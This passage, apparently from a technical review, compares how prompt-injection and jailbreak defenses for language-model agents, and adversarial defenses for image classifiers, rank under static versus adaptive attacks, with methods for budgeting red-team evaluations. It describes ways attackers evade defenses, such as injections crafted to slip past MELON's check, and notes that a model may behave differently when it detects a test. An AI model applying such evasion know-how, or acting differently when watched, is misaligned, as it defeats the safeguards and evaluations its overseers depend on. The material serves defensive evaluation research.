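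Attacks on the MELON defense succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. A search attack without this knowledge succeeded on 76% of tasks with Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker knew the method, it wrote injections that behaved differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

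Search can also miss attacks that people find. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both tried, search succeeded on 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. But up to several hundred people worked on each combination, while the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to compare the defenses, because they followed each original paper's test and used different attacks for different defenses. Their main results therefore show that the defenses did much worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones, but not which defense an evaluator should have chosen.

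### The same search against seven defenses

An appendix to the same paper allows a narrower comparison, with results for one static template and one search attack on a subset of AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent does simulated office work, and some of the material it reads contains injections. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on three models, first for the template and then for search. Model Armor, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters that screen text for attacks.

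| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 35% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 25% → 100% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 31% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 35% → 99% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 33% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
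| MELON | 0% → 89% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 71% |

On Gemini, the static template predicts the order of the defenses well. Of the 18 pairs of defenses that aren't tied on either test, 15 rank the same way on both. On Llama, only 11 of 20 do, barely more than expected by chance. Even so, PIGuard ranks first on both tests with both models.

The template gives no information about GPT-5 Mini because it never succeeded. Search broke the undefended model on 75% of tasks, but someone who saw only the template's eight zeros might conclude that the model needs no defense. More copies of the same template would not have revealed the vulnerability.

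These rankings are rough because the subset has only 80 tasks, the results of the attack search vary a lot from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks for Protect AI because that defense removed the data the attacker wanted. PIGuard leads, but the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard switched on, compared with 74% with no defense, so PIGuard probably stops some attacks by blocking text that the agent needs.

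### Static leaders that finished last

He and colleagues ran several static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defenses, again using AgentDojo. They summarized each defense by the highest ASR that any attack in each group achieved. On Qwen3 4B, this averaged 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The table gives the figures for each defense, taken from their detailed results. DataSentinel, the one defense not yet described, tests whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key.

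| Defense | Qwen3 4B, static | Qwen3 4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, static | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
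| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

On Qwen, MetaSecAlign ranks first in both the static tests and the adaptive attacks, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.48. Under adaptive attacks, PIGuard drops from second place to a tie for fourth, and prompt sandwiching rises from fourth to second.

On Llama, the static and adaptive rankings disagree, with a tau of −0.33. PIGuard and MELON have the two lowest static rates and the two highest adaptive rates. PIGuard's adaptive rate of 35.0% equals the undefended model's worst result. An evaluator who kept only the three best defenses after the static tests would have discarded prompt sandwiching, which did best against the adaptive attacks. Prompt sandwiching doesn't try to recognize injections, which may be why its static and adaptive rates are so similar.

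However, the static attacks ran on 420 test cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which He and colleagues selected because a simple injection had already worked against the undefended model. Some of the average rise may therefore come from using cases that are harder to defend. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much.

The small number of cases also makes the order uncertain. Each case counts for 2.5 percentage points, so MELON and PIGuard differ by a single case on Llama. PIGuard and prompt sandwiching differ by ten cases (14 against 4), which is unlikely to be chance.

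PIGuard's poor result also conflicts with how well it did against Nasr et al.'s search. The strongest attack in He et al. was based on that search, but used smaller models, different cases and a quarter of the queries. A ranking under adaptive attacks evidently doesn't necessarily carry over to another setting either.

### Two ways of training the same models

Shah and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by applying two training methods to the same models with the same data. Both methods teach a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model's answers, while activation consistency training (ACT) trains its internal signals just before it starts to answer. For each defended model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker and gave it 40 attempts at each harmful request.

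| Model | ACT, static | BCT, static | ACT, adaptive | BCT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 18.4% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4% | 51.0% | 14% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1% | 1% |

On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT does clearly worse than ACT under adaptive attacks. It looks slightly better under static attacks, but the difference is one request in about 100, and the 95% intervals (0.2% to 5.5% for ACT, 0% to 3.8% for BCT) overlap almost completely. The static results are too close to rank the two defenses, so the adaptive results reveal a difference between them rather than reverse an established ranking.

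The gap between BCT and ACT under adaptive attack on this model also depends on which requests are counted. The attacker had practiced on 15 of the 100 requests, and it broke BCT on 67% of those but only 6% of the other 85. It broke ACT on none of the 100. The evidence that ACT is better is therefore much weaker on the 85 requests the attacker had not practiced on.

On Gemma the order holds, but ACT's lead grows from 3 points under static attacks to 24 under adaptive ones. The static intervals overlap here too, while the adaptive intervals (29% to 37% and 53% to 61%) are far apart. A developer who treated the static scores as a tie and chose BCT for some other reason would have given up a lot of protection.

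The BCT result on Qwen3 1.7B is lower under the adaptive attack than under the static one. A trained attacker can be weaker than a good set of fixed prompts, so an evaluator should run both.

The prompt-injection tests in the same paper show a clearer reversal. On GPT-OSS 20B, BCT had the lower ASR on all three static benchmarks. On AlpacaFarm, which was also used for the adaptive test, the static ASR was 27.6% for BCT and 39.3% for ACT. Under the adaptive attack, it was 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT, with intervals that don't overlap. On Qwen3 8B, BCT's ASR rose from 2.5% on the static benchmark to 94.4% under the adaptive attack, and ACT's rose from 0.7% to 59.3%.

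Part of the reversal on GPT-OSS may come from how Shah and colleagues measured attack success. The static figure is an average over several attacks, while the adaptive figure counts an example as broken if any of eight attempts works, and the ranking of two defenses can reverse as the number of attempts grows. ACT also interfered more than BCT with the model's ordinary work. The BCT model completed the user's task without obeying the injection in at least one of eight attempts on 68.5% of the examples, compared with 39.8% for the ACT model.

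### Two adaptive attacks that disagree

Replacing a static suite with one adaptive attack doesn't necessarily settle the order. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, ran two adaptive jailbreaks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, against four existing defenses. Both attacks refine their prompts using the defended agent's replies. These are the ASRs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Defense | Direct requests | Fixed jailbreak prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
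|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| GuardAgent | 23.4% | 18.2% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 24.1% | 16.6% | 79.7% | 50.7% |

Direct requests and AutoDAN-Turbo rank the four defenses in opposite orders. Llama Guard 3 scores best against direct requests but worst against AutoDAN-Turbo, which it does almost nothing to stop. The ranking from direct requests mostly holds under X-Teaming, though, where only Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor change places.

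AutoDAN-Turbo is probably the less informative of the two because it breaks nearly every defense. Scores close to 100% make defenses hard to tell apart, just as scores close to zero do. The number of attempts before the first success adds some information. On a stream of 100 requests, that number averaged 4.1 with no defense, 5.7 with Llama Guard 3 and 7.9 with SafeHarbor, so both defenses delayed the attacker even though they rarely stopped it.

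Le and colleagues also tested GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, on which AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded much less often. On each of them, the four defenses rank in the same order under both adaptive attacks, with SafeHarbor first. The disagreement on DeepSeek is therefore more a reason to distrust rankings from an attack that nearly always succeeds than a sign that adaptive attacks generally produce conflicting rankings.

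### What static tests still measure

Static tests can still eliminate defenses that fail against known attacks, which is how Bayoumi and colleagues used them. On Qwen, a method that pretends to delete the user's message before repeating it had the same ASR as no defense, 34.0%, and two methods that insert a fake earlier answer did slightly worse. So there was little reason to run ten attempts per request against any of these methods.

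The method works less well for choosing among defenses with similar scores. Bayoumi and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on the layered defense and the two best defenses that act on the prompt alone. On Qwen, the self-reminder was included at 23.3%, and the next candidate, which tells the model to ignore any directions in the message, was left out at 24.0%, a difference of two requests out of 300. The rejected defense may have been the better one, since nobody tested it against the adaptive attack.

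Static tests can also represent attackers who copy published prompts and give up when those fail. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. For a product whose main problem is casual misuse, the static score may be more relevant.

An attacker doesn't need much skill to be persistent. A 7-billion-parameter model running on a single consumer graphics card succeeded on 41 of 100 requests against the layered defense without seeing any replies. A static attack success rate (ASR) measured with one prompt per request therefore describes only attackers who try once.

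### Unequal effort

The strength of an adaptive attack depends on how much thought, time and computation goes into it. If attackers put more effort into some defenses than others, the ranking may partly reflect that difference. A low adaptive ASR may mean that the defense is robust or that its attackers missed a stronger attack.

The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Participants attacked the same task with and without each defense. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3% with no defense. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. More likely, different people took part, or those who succeeded kept submitting because the competition paid for the shortest working attack.

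One remedy is to give every defense the same attack and the same budget. Shah and colleagues trained each of their prompt-injection attackers on about 19,200 attempts, and Bayoumi and colleagues allowed ten attempts per request throughout. This makes a comparison repeatable, but the same attack may be better suited to breaking one defense than another. In He and colleagues' results on Qwen, an attack called TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, succeeded on 7.5% of cases against DataSentinel and 32.5% against PIGuard. Their genetic search succeeded on 50.0% against both. An evaluator who used only TAP would have given DataSentinel a 25-point lead that disappears under the stronger attack.

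The alternative is to tailor the attack to each defense, as Tramèr and colleagues did. This gives better evidence about each defense on its own, but there is no common unit for the effort put into each attack. Knowing how MELON works gained the attacker 19 points, more than the gap between many of the defenses in these tables.

Designers also tend to put the least effort into attacking their own work, because they have less reason to keep going. Outsiders later found much that the designers of the thirteen image defenses had missed. He et al. and Le et al. each propose a defense that had the lowest adaptive ASR in its own paper, but both papers used general adaptive attacks from earlier work rather than attacks built around the new defense. Their first-place rankings are therefore provisional until someone outside each team has tried to break the defenses.

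An evaluator can reject a defense even if attackers spent different amounts of effort on each defense, because an attack that succeeds on 96% of cases has broken it, no matter how long the attack took to develop. Preferring defense A to defense B is harder to justify unless A's attackers understood how A works and tried at least as hard to break it as B's attackers tried to break B.

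## When to extend the evaluation

An evaluator can reject a defense without further testing if its robust accuracy on the small suite is below a required level. Choosing a defense, publishing its robust accuracy or deploying it requires more testing, because other attacks might succeed where the small suite failed. Dropping a defense because others ranked higher also requires more testing, since the others' scores may be overestimates.

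### Results that call for more testing

When one defense narrowly leads another, how to extend the evaluation depends on why the lead is doubtful. Suppose defense A leads defense B by three points. If the standard error of the difference is two points, the lead may be noise, and the evaluator should test more inputs. If the standard error is only 0.6 points, but the small suite can overestimate the robustness of one kind of defense by five points more than the other, the evaluator should run the full suite on both.

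Even a wide lead is unreliable when the defenses work by different mechanisms. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compares AutoAttack with a program that searches for a suitable attack on each defense. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the 24 defenses tested.

| Defense | ε | AutoAttack | Attack search |
|---|---|---|---|
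| Leading adversarially trained model | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled data | 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Classifier with a detector that rejects low-confidence pictures | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 4/255 | 44.78% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial training plus k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |

The detector at first led the best adversarially trained model by 15 points but ended up 36 points behind, even though it was evaluated at a slightly smaller ε. The k-winners-take-all model went from 20 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training to 27 points behind. The scores of the five leading adversarially trained models in the study changed by at most 0.08 points, and their order stayed the same.

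Extending the evaluation is of little use when all the candidates are ordinary adversarially trained models, unless their measured robustness is very close. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that using 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defenses by less than a percentage point.

Another reason to continue is that the attacks are still finding new successes when the budget runs out. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting an attack's success against its number of rounds and checking that doubling the rounds doesn't increase it. For one defense that Scionis and colleagues tested, robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm was 67.9% at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, so running the same attacks for longer would probably not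 help. Under ℓ1, it was still falling, from 10.8% to 10.0% and then to 9.5%. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses similar "discovery curves" to show how quickly an attacker first succeeds.

A flat curve can mislead, though. Yao and colleagues' program limits the time each attack may spend on an image. With a limit of three seconds or less, it reduced the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy only to 63.56%, 1.35 points below AutoAttack's figure. Raising the limit to 30 seconds reduced accuracy to the 17.70% in the table. Someone who had only doubled the original limit might have seen little change and stopped.

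The signs of masked gradients described earlier also call for more testing. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking each image separately, because an average can hide images that only a gradient-free attack breaks. For language models, a static ASR close to zero is a similar warning, because Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with such rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

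### Successive halving

More defenses may need further testing than the evaluator can test fully. Successive halving is a standard way to divide the testing budget among them. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) extended it to choosing hyperparameters in machine learning in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*.

The evaluator divides the budget equally between rounds, and each round's share equally between the remaining candidates. After each round, the evaluator drops the worse half. With 16 candidates there are four rounds, and each survivor gets twice as much new testing as in the round before. An evaluator who doesn't know how large a budget to set can start small and keep doubling it. According to Jamieson and Talwalkar, this uses at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

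For image defenses, the rounds can follow AutoAttack's sequence of attacks. This example has 16 defenses and 1,000 inputs, and its compute figures are rounded from those Melis and colleagues measured on one model.

| Round | Defenses tested | Attacks so far | Total queries per input | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | APGD with cross-entropy | 190 | 3.0 million |
| 2 | 8 | + targeted APGD | 1,260 | 8.6 million |
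| 3 | 4 | + FAB and Square Attack | 5,800 | 18.2 million |

The three rounds take about 30 million queries, compared with 93 million for running everything on all 16 defenses. The actual reduction would be somewhat smaller, because AutoAttack uses fewer queries on weak defenses, which should drop out early.

### How halving can keep the wrong defenses

Dropping the lower-scoring half of the defenses favors those with masked gradients when the attack overestimates their robustness. Four of Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 models scored highest under APGD with cross-entropy but far lower under AutoAttack, so keeping only the top four after APGD would have discarded the model that was most robust under AutoAttack.

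If a defense with masked gradients displaces a sound one, later rounds can expose the masking, but the sound defense is already out of the evaluation. In the example, if eight of the 16 defenses had masked gradients, they could take all eight places in round 2. The remaining 27 million queries would then show only that every survivor was weak.

Yao and colleagues avoid this problem because they use successive halving to choose attacks, not defenses. Their program works on one defense at a time:

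1. Make an easier version of the defense by removing a layer or replacing its gradient with a smooth approximation. The program computes attacks on this version but counts a success only if it also fools the original.
2. Try 64 attacks, with different losses and settings, on 100 pictures. Keep the best 16.
3. Double the sample to 200 pictures and keep the best four attacks. Double it again to 400 and keep the best one.
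4. Set aside the pictures that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest. The usual result is a sequence of three attacks.

Finding one attack takes 11,200 runs (6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600), each on one picture. Trying all 64 attacks on the 10,000 test pictures would take 640,000 runs.

If an attack breaks 60 of 100 pictures, the defense fails on those 60, but it may have held on the other 40 only because the attack was the wrong one to test it with.

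Yao and colleagues' program also saves computation by using small samples instead of weak attacks, and an evaluator can do the same when comparing defenses. The evaluator could run the full suite from the start, on 125 inputs for all 16 defenses, 250 for the best eight, 500 for the best four and 1,000 for the best two. This would take 29 million queries, about the same as the schedule in the table. A score of 60% on 125 inputs has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a good defense may be eliminated by chance. But sampling error doesn't favor masked defenses, and the evaluator can calculate its size, unlike the size of an overestimate from weak attacks.

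If the first round has to use a weaker suite, it can at least include an attack of a different kind. Running Square Attack on 20 surviving inputs from each of the 16 defenses adds at most 1.6 million queries. If the attack can break a tenth of a defense's surviving inputs, it has an 88% chance of breaking at least one of the 20. It very rarely breaks anything that the APGD attacks missed on a sound model, so a single success is enough reason to distrust the score. (Defenses that behave randomly can defeat Square Attack too, and need an attack that averages over the randomness.)

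The evaluator can also reserve places for different mechanisms. Of the eight places in round 2, five might go to the best adversarially trained models and three to the best detectors, denoisers and other unusual designs. Ranking each group separately is fairer because overestimates of robustness tend to be more similar within a group than between groups. Reserving places also keeps masked defenses from taking all of them, and a promising new idea still gets a closer look.

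After the last round, the evaluator should also test any discarded defense whose last score is above the winner's full-suite score, because it could still beat the winner.

### What a failed attack proves

Once the attacks stop succeeding, the evaluator has to decide how much their failure means. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses, that the target is weak and that it is acceptably safe. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure succeeds against a weak target, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent trials all fail, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the target is weak by

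[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

The evidence in bits is the size of this number's base-2 logarithm, so one bit halves the odds.

Suppose a weak model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to a fixed set of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, this result multiplies the odds that the model is weak by (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, which is 0.38 bits of evidence. Someone who started with even odds would still give the model a 44% chance of being weak.

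If an adaptive campaign would succeed against 90% of weak targets and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is weak by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Even odds become a 10% chance that the target is weak.

A high success rate against weak targets isn't enough by itself. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable targets, five failures provide only 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the more selective campaign. And if it breaks only 30% of weak targets and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure provides 0.36 bits, about as much as the 520 prompts. (Apart from the 30%, the rates are Kaur's own illustrations, not measurements.)

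These calculations require independent trials. When an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the previous reply, Kaur counts one trial instead of 100. A second trial must start over with a different person or random seed and use no information from the first.

### Positive controls

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a target the evaluator knows is weak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

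The simplest control is to run the attack on the model without its defense. An attack that fails there, as the static template did on GPT-5 Mini, provides no evidence about the defense. An attack that succeeds there can still be unsuitable, because the defense may interfere with it without making the model much safer.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a better control for image defenses, the same check that Zhang and colleagues ran on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It keeps nearly all of the defended network:

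1. Take a test picture and generate random variations of it, some well inside the allowed perturbation limit and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. Replace the network's last layer with a new one, trained to put the inner pictures in one class and those at the limit in another. Every picture at the limit is now an adversarial example.
3. Run the original attack on this network, and repeat the procedure for other test pictures. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example at least 95% of the time.
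4. Run a random search with about as many queries. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

The attacks from 11 of 13 published evaluations failed this test. One of them found the planted adversarial examples only 4% of the time, because some layers of the network kept changing their settings during the attack. Fixing those layers and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the success rate to 100%. The repaired attack reduced the real defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

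Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. One flawed evaluation passed even though its code used the model's own answer as the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected mistakes instead of causing them. The test couldn't catch this because the new last layer always classifies the original picture correctly. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since in four cases the later attack that broke a defense also failed the test and its successes were still real.

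Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on defenses that other researchers have already broken. This control is easier to arrange for language models than a new last layer. However, Kaur warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The control would then make the attack look more informative than it is against the real target.

### A different attack or more attempts

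When an attack mostly fails, changing it can be much more useful than repeating it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, agreed. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three kinds of attack.

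| Attack | Attempts per model | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 46,956 | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One persuasive rewording | 7,826 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 7,826 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A tree search can send many prompts in one attempt, so success rates per attempt exaggerate its advantage over static disguises. Comparing the share of requests broken is fairer. On Opus 4.8, trying six static disguises on each request succeeded 80 times, so they broke at most 1.0% of the requests, while running one tree search on each request broke 8.5%.

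The difference matters even more in a small test. If successes were independent, six static attempts on each of 100 requests would have about a 36% chance of all failing against Opus 4.8. Tree searches on the same 100 requests would have less than a 0.02% chance of all failing.

Extending the tree search would probably have gained less than adding another kind of attack. On both Fable models, about half of the tree search's successes came at the first of its three steps. Persuasive rewording also separated Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 by 4.6 points, while tree search separated them by only 0.2. Part of the 4.6-point gap may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1.

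### Choosing which attacks to try first

An evaluator with a large library of attacks has to decide which to spend the budget on. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used a library of 30 attacks and allowed five attempts on each of 100 requests. It compared four ways of ordering the attacks:

- A fixed order ranks them by their success on an earlier set of requests.
- A guided order comes from a language model that reads the request, descriptions of the attacks and their past success rates.
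- Thompson sampling keeps a Beta distribution for each attack's success rate, in which past results carry about as much weight as five attempts. For each request, it draws a random rate from every distribution, tries the attacks from the highest draw down, and updates the distributions of those it tried.
- A combined method starts with the guided order and moves attacks up or down according to their results on the requests tested so far.

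The table shows the share of requests on which each method broke GPT-5.2. Backtranslation is designed to reconstruct the intention behind a request, and SmoothLLM checks whether the model responds consistently to altered copies of the prompt.

| Defense | Fixed order | Guided order | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 79% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62% | 67% | 62.2% | 67% |
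| SmoothLLM | 51% | 54% | 54.8% | 55% |
| Llama Guard | 19% | 28% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

All four methods rank the defenses in the same order, but Llama Guard's lead over SmoothLLM shrinks from 32 points with the fixed order to about 20 with the combined method. Past success rates did not predict well which attacks would work against Llama Guard. The attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the most effective. A small suite of attacks with good records can therefore overestimate a defense that happens to block those attacks.

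Feedback also helps when there are no past results. Without them, trying attacks in random order broke 19% of requests on undefended GPT-5.2, while Thompson sampling broke 64%.

Using feedback makes a defense's score depend on the order of the requests, which is a drawback when comparing defenses. Across five orders, Thompson sampling's success rate varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the model and defense, while the combined method's varied by at most 2. Evaluators who use feedback should test every defense with the same several orders and average the results.

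### When to stop

Researchers disagree about how much effort an evaluation should allow the attacker. Some base the limit on the threat model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI that is meant to represent a realistic adversary. The attacker might replace a single search result or change a few unimportant files, and it can query the target model only a limited number of times, without seeing its internal workings. *Helpful to a Fault* also makes the budget part of the evaluation, because real attackers and defenders have limited time, computing power and money.

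Nasr and colleagues reject such limits on computation. They want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break, and argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker. They see few realistic situations in which someone could run 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000.

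Both groups of researchers limit what a defense must withstand. Carlini and colleagues don't count an attack as a break if it exceeds the perturbation size the defense was designed for. Nasr and colleagues accept defenses that would take more computation to break than current technology can provide.

A limit on an attacker's access is easier to justify than a limit on their effort, because the defender can enforce it. The operator of a language model can restrict how many prompts an account sends, but can't stop an attacker from developing a prompt on a similar model elsewhere and sending only the finished version. An evaluation with a query limit should therefore let the attacker develop attacks on other models beforehand.

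The 24-hour standard takes too much computation for an early comparison. The full suite of Beyer and colleagues takes about six days on one processor for each language model, and a cluster of 64 processors does roughly ten times that much work in a day. That much computation makes more sense for the one or two defenses that someone intends to publish or deploy.

Kaur sets the required evidence by the cost of a mistake. Suppose approving a weak model would cost L times as much as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds of weakness before testing are O₀. The failed attacks must then multiply those odds by

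τ = 1/(L × O₀)

or less. With even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01, or 6.6 bits. Two failures of the 90%-against-10% campaign provide 6.3 bits and three provide 9.5, so the evaluator needs three. With fixed prompts, it would take 915 attempts without a harmful answer if a weak model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many. If the weak model fails on only 0.1%, it would take 9,204. An evaluator who has no positive control and must guess q₁ should guess low, because too high a value makes every failed attack look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.
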